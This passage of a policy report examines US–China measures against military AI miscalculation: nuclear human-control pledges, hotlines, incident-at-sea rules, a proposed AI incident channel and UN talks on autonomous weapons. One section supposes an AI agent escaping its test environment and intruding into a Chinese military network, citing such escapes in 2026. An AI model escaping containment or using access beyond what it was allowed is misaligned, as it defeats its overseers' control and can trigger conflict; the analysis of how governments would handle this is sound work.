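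McGuire would insist that a person make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he expects AI would probably make many decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear use. For the foreseeable future, he would also accept a clear rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons, because they would add little military value. The 2024 pledge does not specify whether it covers only the first decision to use nuclear weapons or every such decision.

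### A defensive system fires in seconds

Guns such as Phalanx can fire by themselves while an officer supervises, because a ship may have only seconds to stop a missile.

The officer may have little real power to intervene. If the system fires 10 seconds after detecting a target and she needs 15 seconds to recognise it as a friendly aircraft, she is on the loop but can't prevent the shot. Her real control comes earlier, when she decides whether to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. Having crews at their posts did not prevent Patriot batteries from killing three allied airmen in 2003.

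The nuclear pledges do not apply to such a weapon. Bessent's phrase "any military decisions" might forbid it, depending on whether switching it on counts as human involvement, while "major military actions" would probably allow it. The word "major" creates a loophole, but it also leaves room for defenses like this one, and no navy would accept a rule that left its ships open to missiles.

But speed is a poor basis for deciding which weapons may fire without human approval, since shooting down a crewed aircraft is far more likely to start a war than destroying a missile. Governments could let machines fire at missiles on their own but require a person's approval before they fire at crewed ships and aircraft. This rule would not have prevented either Patriot accident if the software had still mistaken the aircraft for missiles, but it would be much clearer than one that relies on the word "major".

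### Whether a narrow pledge is worth having

Saltini and Pan argue that preventing a machine from launching nuclear weapons by itself does little to reduce the real risks, which come from faulty warnings, bad advice and too little time. They also note that states cannot easily check each other's promises, and worry that a pledge creates a false sense of security.

They would rather have the United States and China agree on a limit on the chance of an accidental nuclear launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year, and let each country decide how to meet it. American regulators took a similar approach to nuclear power. By 1986 they had set a target of less than one accidental large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

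A numerical limit would cover every way AI could contribute to a mistaken launch. Engineers would also have to state how reliable they think each safeguard is, including the human ones. If all nine nuclear-armed states exactly met the limit, the total risk would be about 1 in 1.1 million a year.

It is hard to know whether anyone has met this standard. A state cannot measure how often its leaders would believe a false warning in a real crisis, in the way that engineers can test valves and pumps or regulators can inspect a reactor. In the calculation above, changing one guess about the officers made the risk 50 times as great. A government that wanted to use more AI could choose guesses that allowed it, and its rivals would not see how it had reached its result. Saltini and Pan concede that this kind of analysis deals poorly with human and organisational failures. They say that if the risk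 cannot be calculated with confidence, that will at least show that a promise of human control is not enough.

Supporters of the pledge can reply that it was meant to be narrow. McGuire told ChinaTalk that a rule against AI anywhere in nuclear command would be "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve early warning. Such a rule would forbid, for example, software that checks for innocent explanations of an alarm. McGuire and Vaddi see the pledge as a starting point, valuable because China so rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy.

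Automated launch is also a more realistic danger than the critics suggest. Some teams in Schneider's crisis games chose it, and Schwartz and Horowitz's survey of MPs suggests that a leader might gain something by threatening to automate launch. A government that has publicly promised never to do so would find it somewhat harder to break that promise in a crisis, because officers and allies could hold it to its word.

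The pledge is weakest as a signal between rivals. A state secretly automating its launch system would lose nothing by promising not to, so neither Washington nor Beijing can learn much about the other's software from Biden's and Xi's statements.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposed that Trump and Xi extend the 2024 pledge to other nuclear powers and have their officials work out how to implement and verify it. The two leaders could also add the word "informing", which the United States, Britain and France already accept, and say what it requires, for instance by promising that no warning would reach a leader until someone had checked it against data that the warning software had not processed. As of July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states had no active talks on how to put human control into practice.

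## Hotlines, incident warnings and rules for encounters

If a machine does something its government did not intend, a rival government still has to decide how to respond, and confidence-building measures can help it decide well. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes these measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Examples include hotlines, advance notice of missile tests and rules for ships that meet at sea, none of which requires a country to give up weapons.

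### How they work without trust or enforcement

No court punishes states that ignore hotlines or similar measures, but states use them because each side gets something that it would lose by cheating. A government that announces a missile test reveals very little, since its rival's satellites would detect the launch anyway, and it reduces the risk that a radar crew will mistake the test for an attack. If it stops sending notices, it will probably stop receiving them too.

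If two states each announce 95 of every 100 missile tests, each side's radar crews have five unexplained launches to worry about instead of 100. The notices are useful even to a government that assumes its rival would lie, because an attack would be hard to disguise as an announced test. A test usually involves one missile from a known site, while an attack on a large nuclear arsenal would need hundreds.

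Confidence-building measures work best when one side has misunderstood an event and the side that knows the truth wants to correct the mistake. They are much less useful against the errors that Fearon describes in his account of war. A government that exaggerates its resolve in public has the same reason to exaggerate it over a private line. A hotline also can't help if automatic systems misread each other and respond within seconds.

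Even a true message helps only if it reaches the right people. On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a large rocket rising off Norway, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews, so a faster line between Oslo and Moscow would not have prevented the alarm. Historians disagree about how dangerous it was.

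### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. To save time, he later announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened that August.

The link used teleprinters, though many people imagine it as a red telephone. Its main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated the message. Written messages gave leaders a record and some time to think, and avoided the risk of an interpreter making a mistake in a tense conversation.

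The memorandum required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. It reserved the link for emergencies but did not define what counted as an emergency. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, often using passages from literature, so both sides knew that the equipment worked and was staffed.

The hotline's first major use was in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. Johnson told Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. The message was believable because the Soviet navy could watch where the aircraft went.

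The hotline made it easier to deliver threats as well as to explain actions. Two days later, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The hotline connected leaders, but it was ships' captains who kept getting into trouble. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships on successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for such encounters:

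- Ships watching the other side's forces stay at a safe distance and keep out of their formations.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Ships use agreed signals to show what they are about to do.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
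- The two navies exchange information about incidents and meet every year to review them.

The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail. Soviet negotiators wanted a minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, so captains still had to judge what was safe.

American naval officials reported far fewer dangerous incidents in the following years. In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, well over 100 American and Soviet warships crowded into the Mediterranean without a serious collision. Relations between the two countries had also improved, so the agreement may not be the only reason. But the navies kept up their annual meetings after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped.

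Rules of this kind work less well when one side objects to the other's presence. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters where Moscow said the Americans had no right to be. China also objects to American patrols near its coast. It agreed with the United States on rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015. Yet in 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

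### An agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft

The 1972 agreement defines a warship as having a crew under naval discipline, and its definition of aircraft covers only "manned" ones. To fill this gap, Horowitz favours an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which he and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021. States would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near other countries' forces. They could also agree on signals to show that a machine was in control.

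Suppose a Chinese destroyer meets an American autonomous vessel that holds its course and does not answer the radio. The destroyer's captain may take the silence for defiance. An agreement could require such vessels to show a particular light, broadcast their operators' contact details and stay at least two kilometres from crewed ships. If one came closer, the captain would have good reason to suspect a malfunction and could ask the operators about it. He might still fire, but he would be less likely to do so because of a misunderstanding.

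The incentives would be weaker than in 1972, because a navy that sends an uncrewed vessel to manoeuvre dangerously close to another warship doesn't put its own crew at risk. States would also hesitate to reveal how their software behaves. If China knew that an American vessel always gave way at two kilometres, it could use a few fishing boats to drive the vessel out of an area. The two navies would probably have to publish some safety rules and keep the rest of the software secret.

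They could start with the simpler question of whether one side may pick up the other's drone. The 1972 agreement contains no rule on this. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew took an American underwater drone out of the sea off the Philippines while the crew of its parent ship protested over the radio. China returned the drone five days later.

### The channel Trump and Xi agreed to create

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them largely as a way to stabilise the overall relationship, while the American side wanted a specialised forum on managing risks. The White House and the State Department led for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led for China. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic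 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the talks did not continue under the next American president, mainly because of how they were staffed.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI again. On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for economic policy, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the next day, reported that the proposal left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

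The United States and China announced an agreement at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the governments' texts, which are only a few sentences long.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
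| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Since the Trump administration uses "SI" to mean AI, the two texts may have the same scope. But Bessent later spoke of serious incidents involving a country's "SI models". A government could read that phrase as covering an advanced language model that breaks into a network, but not the navigation software of a stray drone.

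According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications. It is unclear how that work fits with the AI channel. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the September AI talks as part of a round of trade consultations. Treasury and trade officials may be the easiest for each side to reach at the moment, but they do not command warships or defend military networks.

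### What November added

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the planned dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release, human authority over consequential decisions, and a way for either government to warn the other quickly. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list these subjects. Neither government had said who would staff the warning channel, what they would have to report or what the recipient should do next. They also had not announced a separate date for the November exchange.

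The 1963 memorandum did not define an emergency, so a channel can work with a vague threshold. But the memorandum did specify the equipment, the route and each government's duty to get messages to its leader, and a nuclear crisis is easier to recognise than an AI incident worth reporting. The officers would soon stop reading the reports if every model error counted, while a channel reserved for disasters might go unused for years, leaving nobody sure whether it worked.

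Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American restrictions on Chinese access to chips took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. Besides the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described, the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The phrase refers to the whole relationship, including trade, not just nuclear forces.

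The plan might still be a good place for the channel's rules. In September the Chinese foreign ministry had called the AI dialogue integral to that kind of relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But no result the two governments are known to have announced in Shenzhen settled the channel's staffing, threshold or procedures.

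As of 5 December, the leaders' next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In July, unnamed sources described it as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026). The two presidents are unlikely to spend their time there on message formats, so officials would have to bring them a draft.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

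Two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published proposals in September, shortly before the New York meeting, that include some of the missing details. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises the proposals.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only people should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under somebody else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack had been ordered.

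Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive software could respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack. He also proposes forbidding AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, protecting infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and agreeing on a definition of "meaningful human control".

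Sisson's rule would make an incident somewhat easier to interpret. If an AI system attacked a nuclear command network today, the system might have malfunctioned, a government might have ordered the attack, or a government might have deliberately let the system choose its own targets. If both governments kept the rule, the third explanation could be excluded, and they would need to use the hotline only to settle whether a person had ordered the attack.

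But the rule would still allow a person to order such an attack, and the victim might respond just as violently. Sisson's and Jiang's wording also concerns attacks, but a network's operator often cannot tell an attack from spying. A stronger rule would keep AI agents out of nuclear command networks. Intelligence agencies in both countries would probably resist it because they want to know what the other side's nuclear forces are doing.

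Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China has an obvious office to consider them, the arms control department of its Foreign Ministry, which handles AI. But in Washington, responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon.

### An American agent in a Chinese military network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes from its test environment, as several models did in 2026. The agent enters a Chinese military supply network that serves both conventional and nuclear missile units, and the company discovers the intrusion.

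The channel connects governments, so the company first has to tell Washington, and it may want to consult its lawyers before it does. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the lack of a role for private companies as a weakness of the proposed system. Washington then has to decide who will call Beijing. The Treasury negotiated the channel, the Pentagon has its own line to the Chinese military, and the intelligence agencies will want to know whether a warning could expose their operations.

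In China, the Foreign Ministry may receive the message while the armed forces run the network. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* notes that Washington has long avoided treating the Chinese defence minister as the American defence secretary's counterpart. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission commands China's armed forces. If the two governments have not settled these questions beforehand, word of what happened could be slow to reach the right Chinese officer.

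The American message could give the times of the intrusion, the addresses of the computers involved, the accounts the agent used and the files it opened. Chinese investigators could compare these details with their own records. If they matched, the investigators would know that the Americans had a genuine record of at least part of the intrusion, but not whether somebody had ordered it. The company could hand over the agent's instructions and written reasoning, but an intelligence agency could forge those.

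Beijing should therefore give the most weight to actions Washington would be reluctant to take if it were lying. For example, Washington could explain exactly how the agent got in, which would let China close a route that a spy agency would want to keep. It could also report the intrusion before China noticed it.

The table shows how much these steps might help. Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an American intrusion of this kind is an accident in ordinary times, and a 5 per cent chance during a blockade of Taiwan. Each row treats the American response as a single piece of evidence.

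| What Washington does | Chance of this after an accident | Chance after a deliberate intrusion | Beijing's revised belief in an accident, ordinary times | During a blockade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it was an accident | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| Also reveals how the agent got in, once China has complained | 80% | 10% | 67% | 30% |
| Reveals all this before China notices | 50% | 2% | 86% | 57% |

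A bare statement achieves almost nothing. An early, detailed warning is much more convincing, but Beijing would still have serious doubts during a blockade. Beijing would also need some explanation of why an American company had been testing a hacking agent at such a time.

Beijing might instead find the intruder first and ask Washington about it. If the company does not yet know that its agent escaped, Washington's honest answer would be "we are looking into it", which would sound evasive. Beijing may also prefer not to ask, since the question would reveal what its defenders can detect.

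A channel can even make an accident look worse. If the United States usually reported such incidents promptly, Beijing might take silence as evidence of spying, even if nobody in Washington knew about the intrusion. The governments would need to agree that a missing warning proves very little, and allow a country to report that it is still investigating.

### When nobody answers

The main objection to these measures is that China may not answer the phone. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation. American officials also failed to reach their Chinese counterparts after the bombing of the Chinese embassy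 in Belgrade in 1999, according to Lim and Kok.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks the problem lies in how the Chinese state makes decisions. AsiaOne quotes her view that nobody in the system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A new hotline would not by itself shorten that delay.

Officials who talk regularly may find it easier to talk in a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The operators of the Washington-Moscow teleprinter link had one from 1963, because they tested the link every hour. A Tsinghua scholar cited in the newsletter aisafetychina suggests joint or parallel exercises based on imagined AI incidents. Once a month, the two teams could practise reporting an escaped AI agent and measure how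 long the message took to reach the people who run the network.

China might cancel the practice when relations worsened. It suspended several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and the two countries agreed to resume talks between their defence officials in November 2023. The United States and Russia have done better with routine technical messages. Their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres have exchanged notices around the clock since 1988. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches.

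Freeman's objection is weaker if Chinese officers are authorized in advance to receive messages. Austin wanted a conversation, for which his counterpart would have needed a position to defend. With an incident report, a duty officer would only have to confirm receipt and pass it on. Xi could approve that once, in peacetime, with little political risk, because confirming receipt would not commit China to accepting the American explanation. The officer's superiors might still take days to reply, but they would have the American account while they decided.

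Agreed message formats would help too. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, without requiring the two countries to trust each other first. A form might cover the affected system, whether the agent was still active, whether its actions were unauthorised or still under investigation, and when the next update would come. A set time for that update would give Chinese commanders a reason to wait. Officers on both sides would also have agreed how to translate every category before they needed to use the form.

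These replies do not answer every Chinese concern. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared crisis hotlines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. If better communication halved the chance that an American patrol led to a clash, but the United States then sent twice as many patrols, the overall risk would be the same. Beijing may also think that uncertainty about its response makes American commanders more careful. The seat belt argument is stronger for patrols near China's coast than for escaped AI agents, since neither government has much reason to want more escaped agents.

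### A channel can carry lies

The balloon incident involved disbelief as well as an unanswered phone call. The day before the shootdown, China publicly expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian weather airship that wind had blown off course. Washington did not believe this and called the balloon a surveillance device. The Pentagon later said the balloon had not collected intelligence while it crossed the country, and American officials thought wind might have affected its route. China's explanation seems to have been false about what the balloon was but partly true about how it got there, and the false part made the rest harder to believe.

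Leaders have also lied through private channels. In 1962 Khrushchev assured the Kennedys that Moscow was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba. He did this through Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who passed private messages to the president's brother. When President Jimmy Carter used the hotline in December 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops. Carter publicly called this false, because Soviet forces had overthrown and killed the leader who had supposedly invited them.

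A state could tell a similar lie about AI. It might attack a rival's military network, claim that an AI agent had escaped, and use the hours of confusion to continue the attack. The lie might be more convincing if the two countries had already exchanged dozens of accurate reports. The liar would also lose more, since it could no longer expect anyone to believe its reports of real accidents. That loss may not matter much to a government about to start a war.

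The recipient can limit what a lie achieves by treating the message as a reason to delay retaliation, but not as a reason to relax its defences. In the example, Chinese operators could disconnect the supply network and search it for other intruders while they waited for the next American update. They could do this before deciding whether to believe Washington. Waiting would be harder if the agent had disabled the communications that China needed for a second strike, because China's leaders might then fear losing the ability to retaliate if they waited even a few hours.

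## Declarations and United Nations talks

Dozens of states use AI in their armed forces, and many of them want common rules. Since 2023, groups of states have produced four main declarations on military AI, none of them legally binding. In November 2026, the members of a UN weapons convention agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Throughout these efforts, it has been difficult to get the United States, China and Russia to accept the same text.

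### What a declaration can do without legal force

Other states learn from a declaration what to expect. If 50 governments have promised to be able to switch off a malfunctioning weapon, a navy that lets an uncrewed vessel circle a foreign warship for two days will have to explain why. No court can punish the navy, but its allies may become less willing to operate alongside its vessels.

Declarations can also spread testing standards. A small navy buying its first autonomous boat can copy a published list of tests instead of writing its own, and a manufacturer that sells to 20 navies has reason to build a boat that passes. States can adopt the standards without trusting each other, because each wants its own weapons to work properly. Their rivals also benefit, since they encounter fewer weapons that act in ways nobody ordered.

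Promises have more force when other states can tell who has broken them. In April 2022, five months after a Russian test scattered debris in orbit, the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles fired from the earth. More than 30 other states have made the same promise, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed it by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China opposed. If a state broke this promise, other countries' radars could track the fragments, but if a state skipped the tests on its targeting software, there would be no such trace until the software failed.

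### The American declaration and the three summits

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. At the summit, the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November.

The declaration's ten measures mostly concern good management. The text, reprinted with commentary in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, places military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Endorsing states should review new systems for legality, train operators to resist automation bias, test each system for well-defined tasks and be able to deactivate any that behaves unexpectedly. Senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses.

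The State Department announced in November 2023 that 47 states had endorsed the declaration (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023). By the following March, 54 states had endorsed it, and they planned three working groups to put its measures into practice (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024).

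| Document | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| The Hague, Call to Action, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, Blueprint for Action, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, Pathways to Action, 2026 | 45 | No | No | No |

The Dutch hosts of the first summit did not invite Russia, which had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year earlier. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that China and Russia may have objected more to who wrote the American declaration than to its content. That is plausible for China, which endorsed the Hague document at about the same time, although that document also asked less of its supporters.

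The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was a setback. Only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed its 20 principles on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40 later that month and was unsure whether there would be a fourth summit. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* now lists 45 endorsing states.

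Some governments were uneasy because the new text, though not binding, was more concrete, according to a UN researcher cited in The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. It still left them plenty of freedom. For example, it encourages states to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", which allows a government to share nothing.

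Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the Spanish list. But Japan, South Korea and the Philippines are also on it, and a clash involving one of their uncrewed vessels could draw in the United States and China. Better testing in those countries would therefore reduce the risk somewhat, even if neither great power ever signed.

These documents focus much more on how states manage their own forces than on escalation between states. The Hague document lists unintended escalation among its concerns. The first version of the American declaration included a promise to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but the revised version left it out. The Seoul document brought the promise back and mentioned the risk of miscalculation.

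China did not endorse the Seoul document in September 2024, but two months later Xi and Biden made their narrower pledge, which leaves out the word "informing". That word may have been one of China's objections, or China may just have been wary of a process led by American allies.

### The Chinese and American positions

China had set out its own principles in December 2021, in a position paper on military AI that it submitted to a UN conference in Geneva. The paper deals more directly with miscalculation than the American declaration. In it, China asked states, and major powers especially, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and to avoid increasing strategic miscalculation, damaging mutual trust or causing conflicts to escalate. China also called for weapons to remain under human control.

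The principle against seeking absolute advantage addresses the fear of falling permanently behind, which can lead to preventive attacks. But no government would admit to seeking absolute advantage, and the paper gives no way to tell it from ordinary modernisation. A country that thinks it is behind also gives up less by accepting the principle.

China has been more cautious about specific rules. In a 2022 working paper, it said states should ban autonomous weapons that have five features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they kill indiscriminately. Few armed forces would want such weapons, so a ban would change little. On 29 October 2026, China abstained when 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it.

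At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). He also said that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). In July, Xi had told a conference in Shanghai that countries should share governance rules and technical standards.

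The two positions differ less in practice than these speeches suggest. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination between two countries, and Trump had already accepted some of that by agreeing to the AI dialogue and incident channel. Trump, Xi and Putin also met in Shenzhen that day, and EconoTimes reported that their declaration pledged a dialogue on nuclear risk but contained no new arms-control agreement. The most capable states seem more willing to deal with each other directly than to accept a text that 50 others helped write.

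### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members, bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, each binding only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before armies began using them. The convention's members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next.

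The Geneva talks decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. If each of the 128 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all would accept it only about 28 per cent of the time. The actual chance was lower because several major military powers firmly opposed binding rules.

The main proposals, as the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun sets them out in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), differed in both ambition and speed.

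| Proposal | What experts would draft | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five other states | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Conference document | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An "instrument" of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

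The United States argued that states could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It added that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about speed is generally sound, but under the American timetable the first version of the non-binding text would have arrived a year or two after the proposed treaty drafts.

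Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Russia also fought over procedure, blocking the agenda on the first day, and the talks continued informally. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and offered to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer included the prohibitions.

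Diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, beginning with a session on 1–5 March 2027, and then recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. This is a modest advance on the group's previous task, which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But the experts also work by consensus, so the United States or Russia can still block a recommendation for a binding protocol in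 2028.

### A lawful attack can still start a war

The Geneva talks concern international humanitarian law, which governs how states fight, including whom they may attack and how much harm to civilians is excessive. Most of that law does not address whether an attack will widen a war. A crewed submarine like the one sunk in RAND's wargame is a legitimate military target in wartime, so an autonomous weapon could sink one while fully complying with these rules and still cause the escalation both governments had hoped to avoid.

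The text that the experts adopted in September 2026 is also limited to autonomous weapons that can kill. It leaves out warning software, language models that advise commanders, and agents that break into computer networks. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not address most of the ways AI could cause a miscalculation.

Some of the September text would still help, including its limits on the kinds of target a weapon may attack, how long it may operate and over what area, and its call for the ability to deactivate weapons where feasible. An autonomous boat travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could get at most 240 kilometres from its release point in six hours, but up to 4,800 kilometres in five days. Limiting it to six hours protects civilians and also makes it less likely to stray into another country's waters during a crisis.

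Such a limit would reassure a rival only if the rival knew the numbers. The September text tells states to set appropriate limits but does not specify them, and a military may want to keep its limits secret so that an enemy cannot wait for the boat to shut down.

### Rules without the most capable states

Some campaigners want to take the issue outside the convention. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for this, and Løvold comes to the same conclusion. The ban on anti-personnel mines is a good precedent. After members of the same convention failed to agree on one in 1996, Canada and others negotiated it elsewhere. The United States, Russia and China never joined the resulting 1997 treaty, but most of the world gave up the mines, legal trade in them almost ended, and the United States largely stopped using them.

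The mine-ban treaty was meant to protect civilians, and every country that gave up mines made some civilians safer. Miscalculation between great powers depends much more on a few states. Suppose a common testing standard halves malfunctions among the uncrewed vessels it covers. If the states willing to adopt it own 20 per cent of the uncrewed vessels in a disputed sea, malfunctions there would fall by 10 per cent. If only the United States and China adopted it, and together they owned 60 per cent of the vessels, malfunctions would fall by 30 per cent.

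The mine treaty also shows that fear can weaken a norm. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to withdraw from it because they felt threatened by Russia, which had never been bound by it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure if members thought they might soon have to fight a state outside it.

In Seoul, more than 60 states endorsed a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, and the promise has survived a change of American government. This gives supporters of broad forums only limited evidence, because the promise was American policy before it appeared in any summit document, and the new administration gave up little by keeping it. American support for the forums themselves proved less durable. The United States launched the Political Declaration in 2023, but it voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command in 2025 and declined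 to endorse the A Coruña document in 2026.

Broad forums may have more influence as places where diplomats work out language that the great powers can later borrow. At the A Coruña summit, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, took part in discussions of confidence-building measures that drew on the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue (UNIDIR, 2026). Washington and Beijing could take the September 2026 wording on time and area limits, agree on numbers for the waters around Taiwan, and put both into an agreement on autonomous ships without either joining a treaty.

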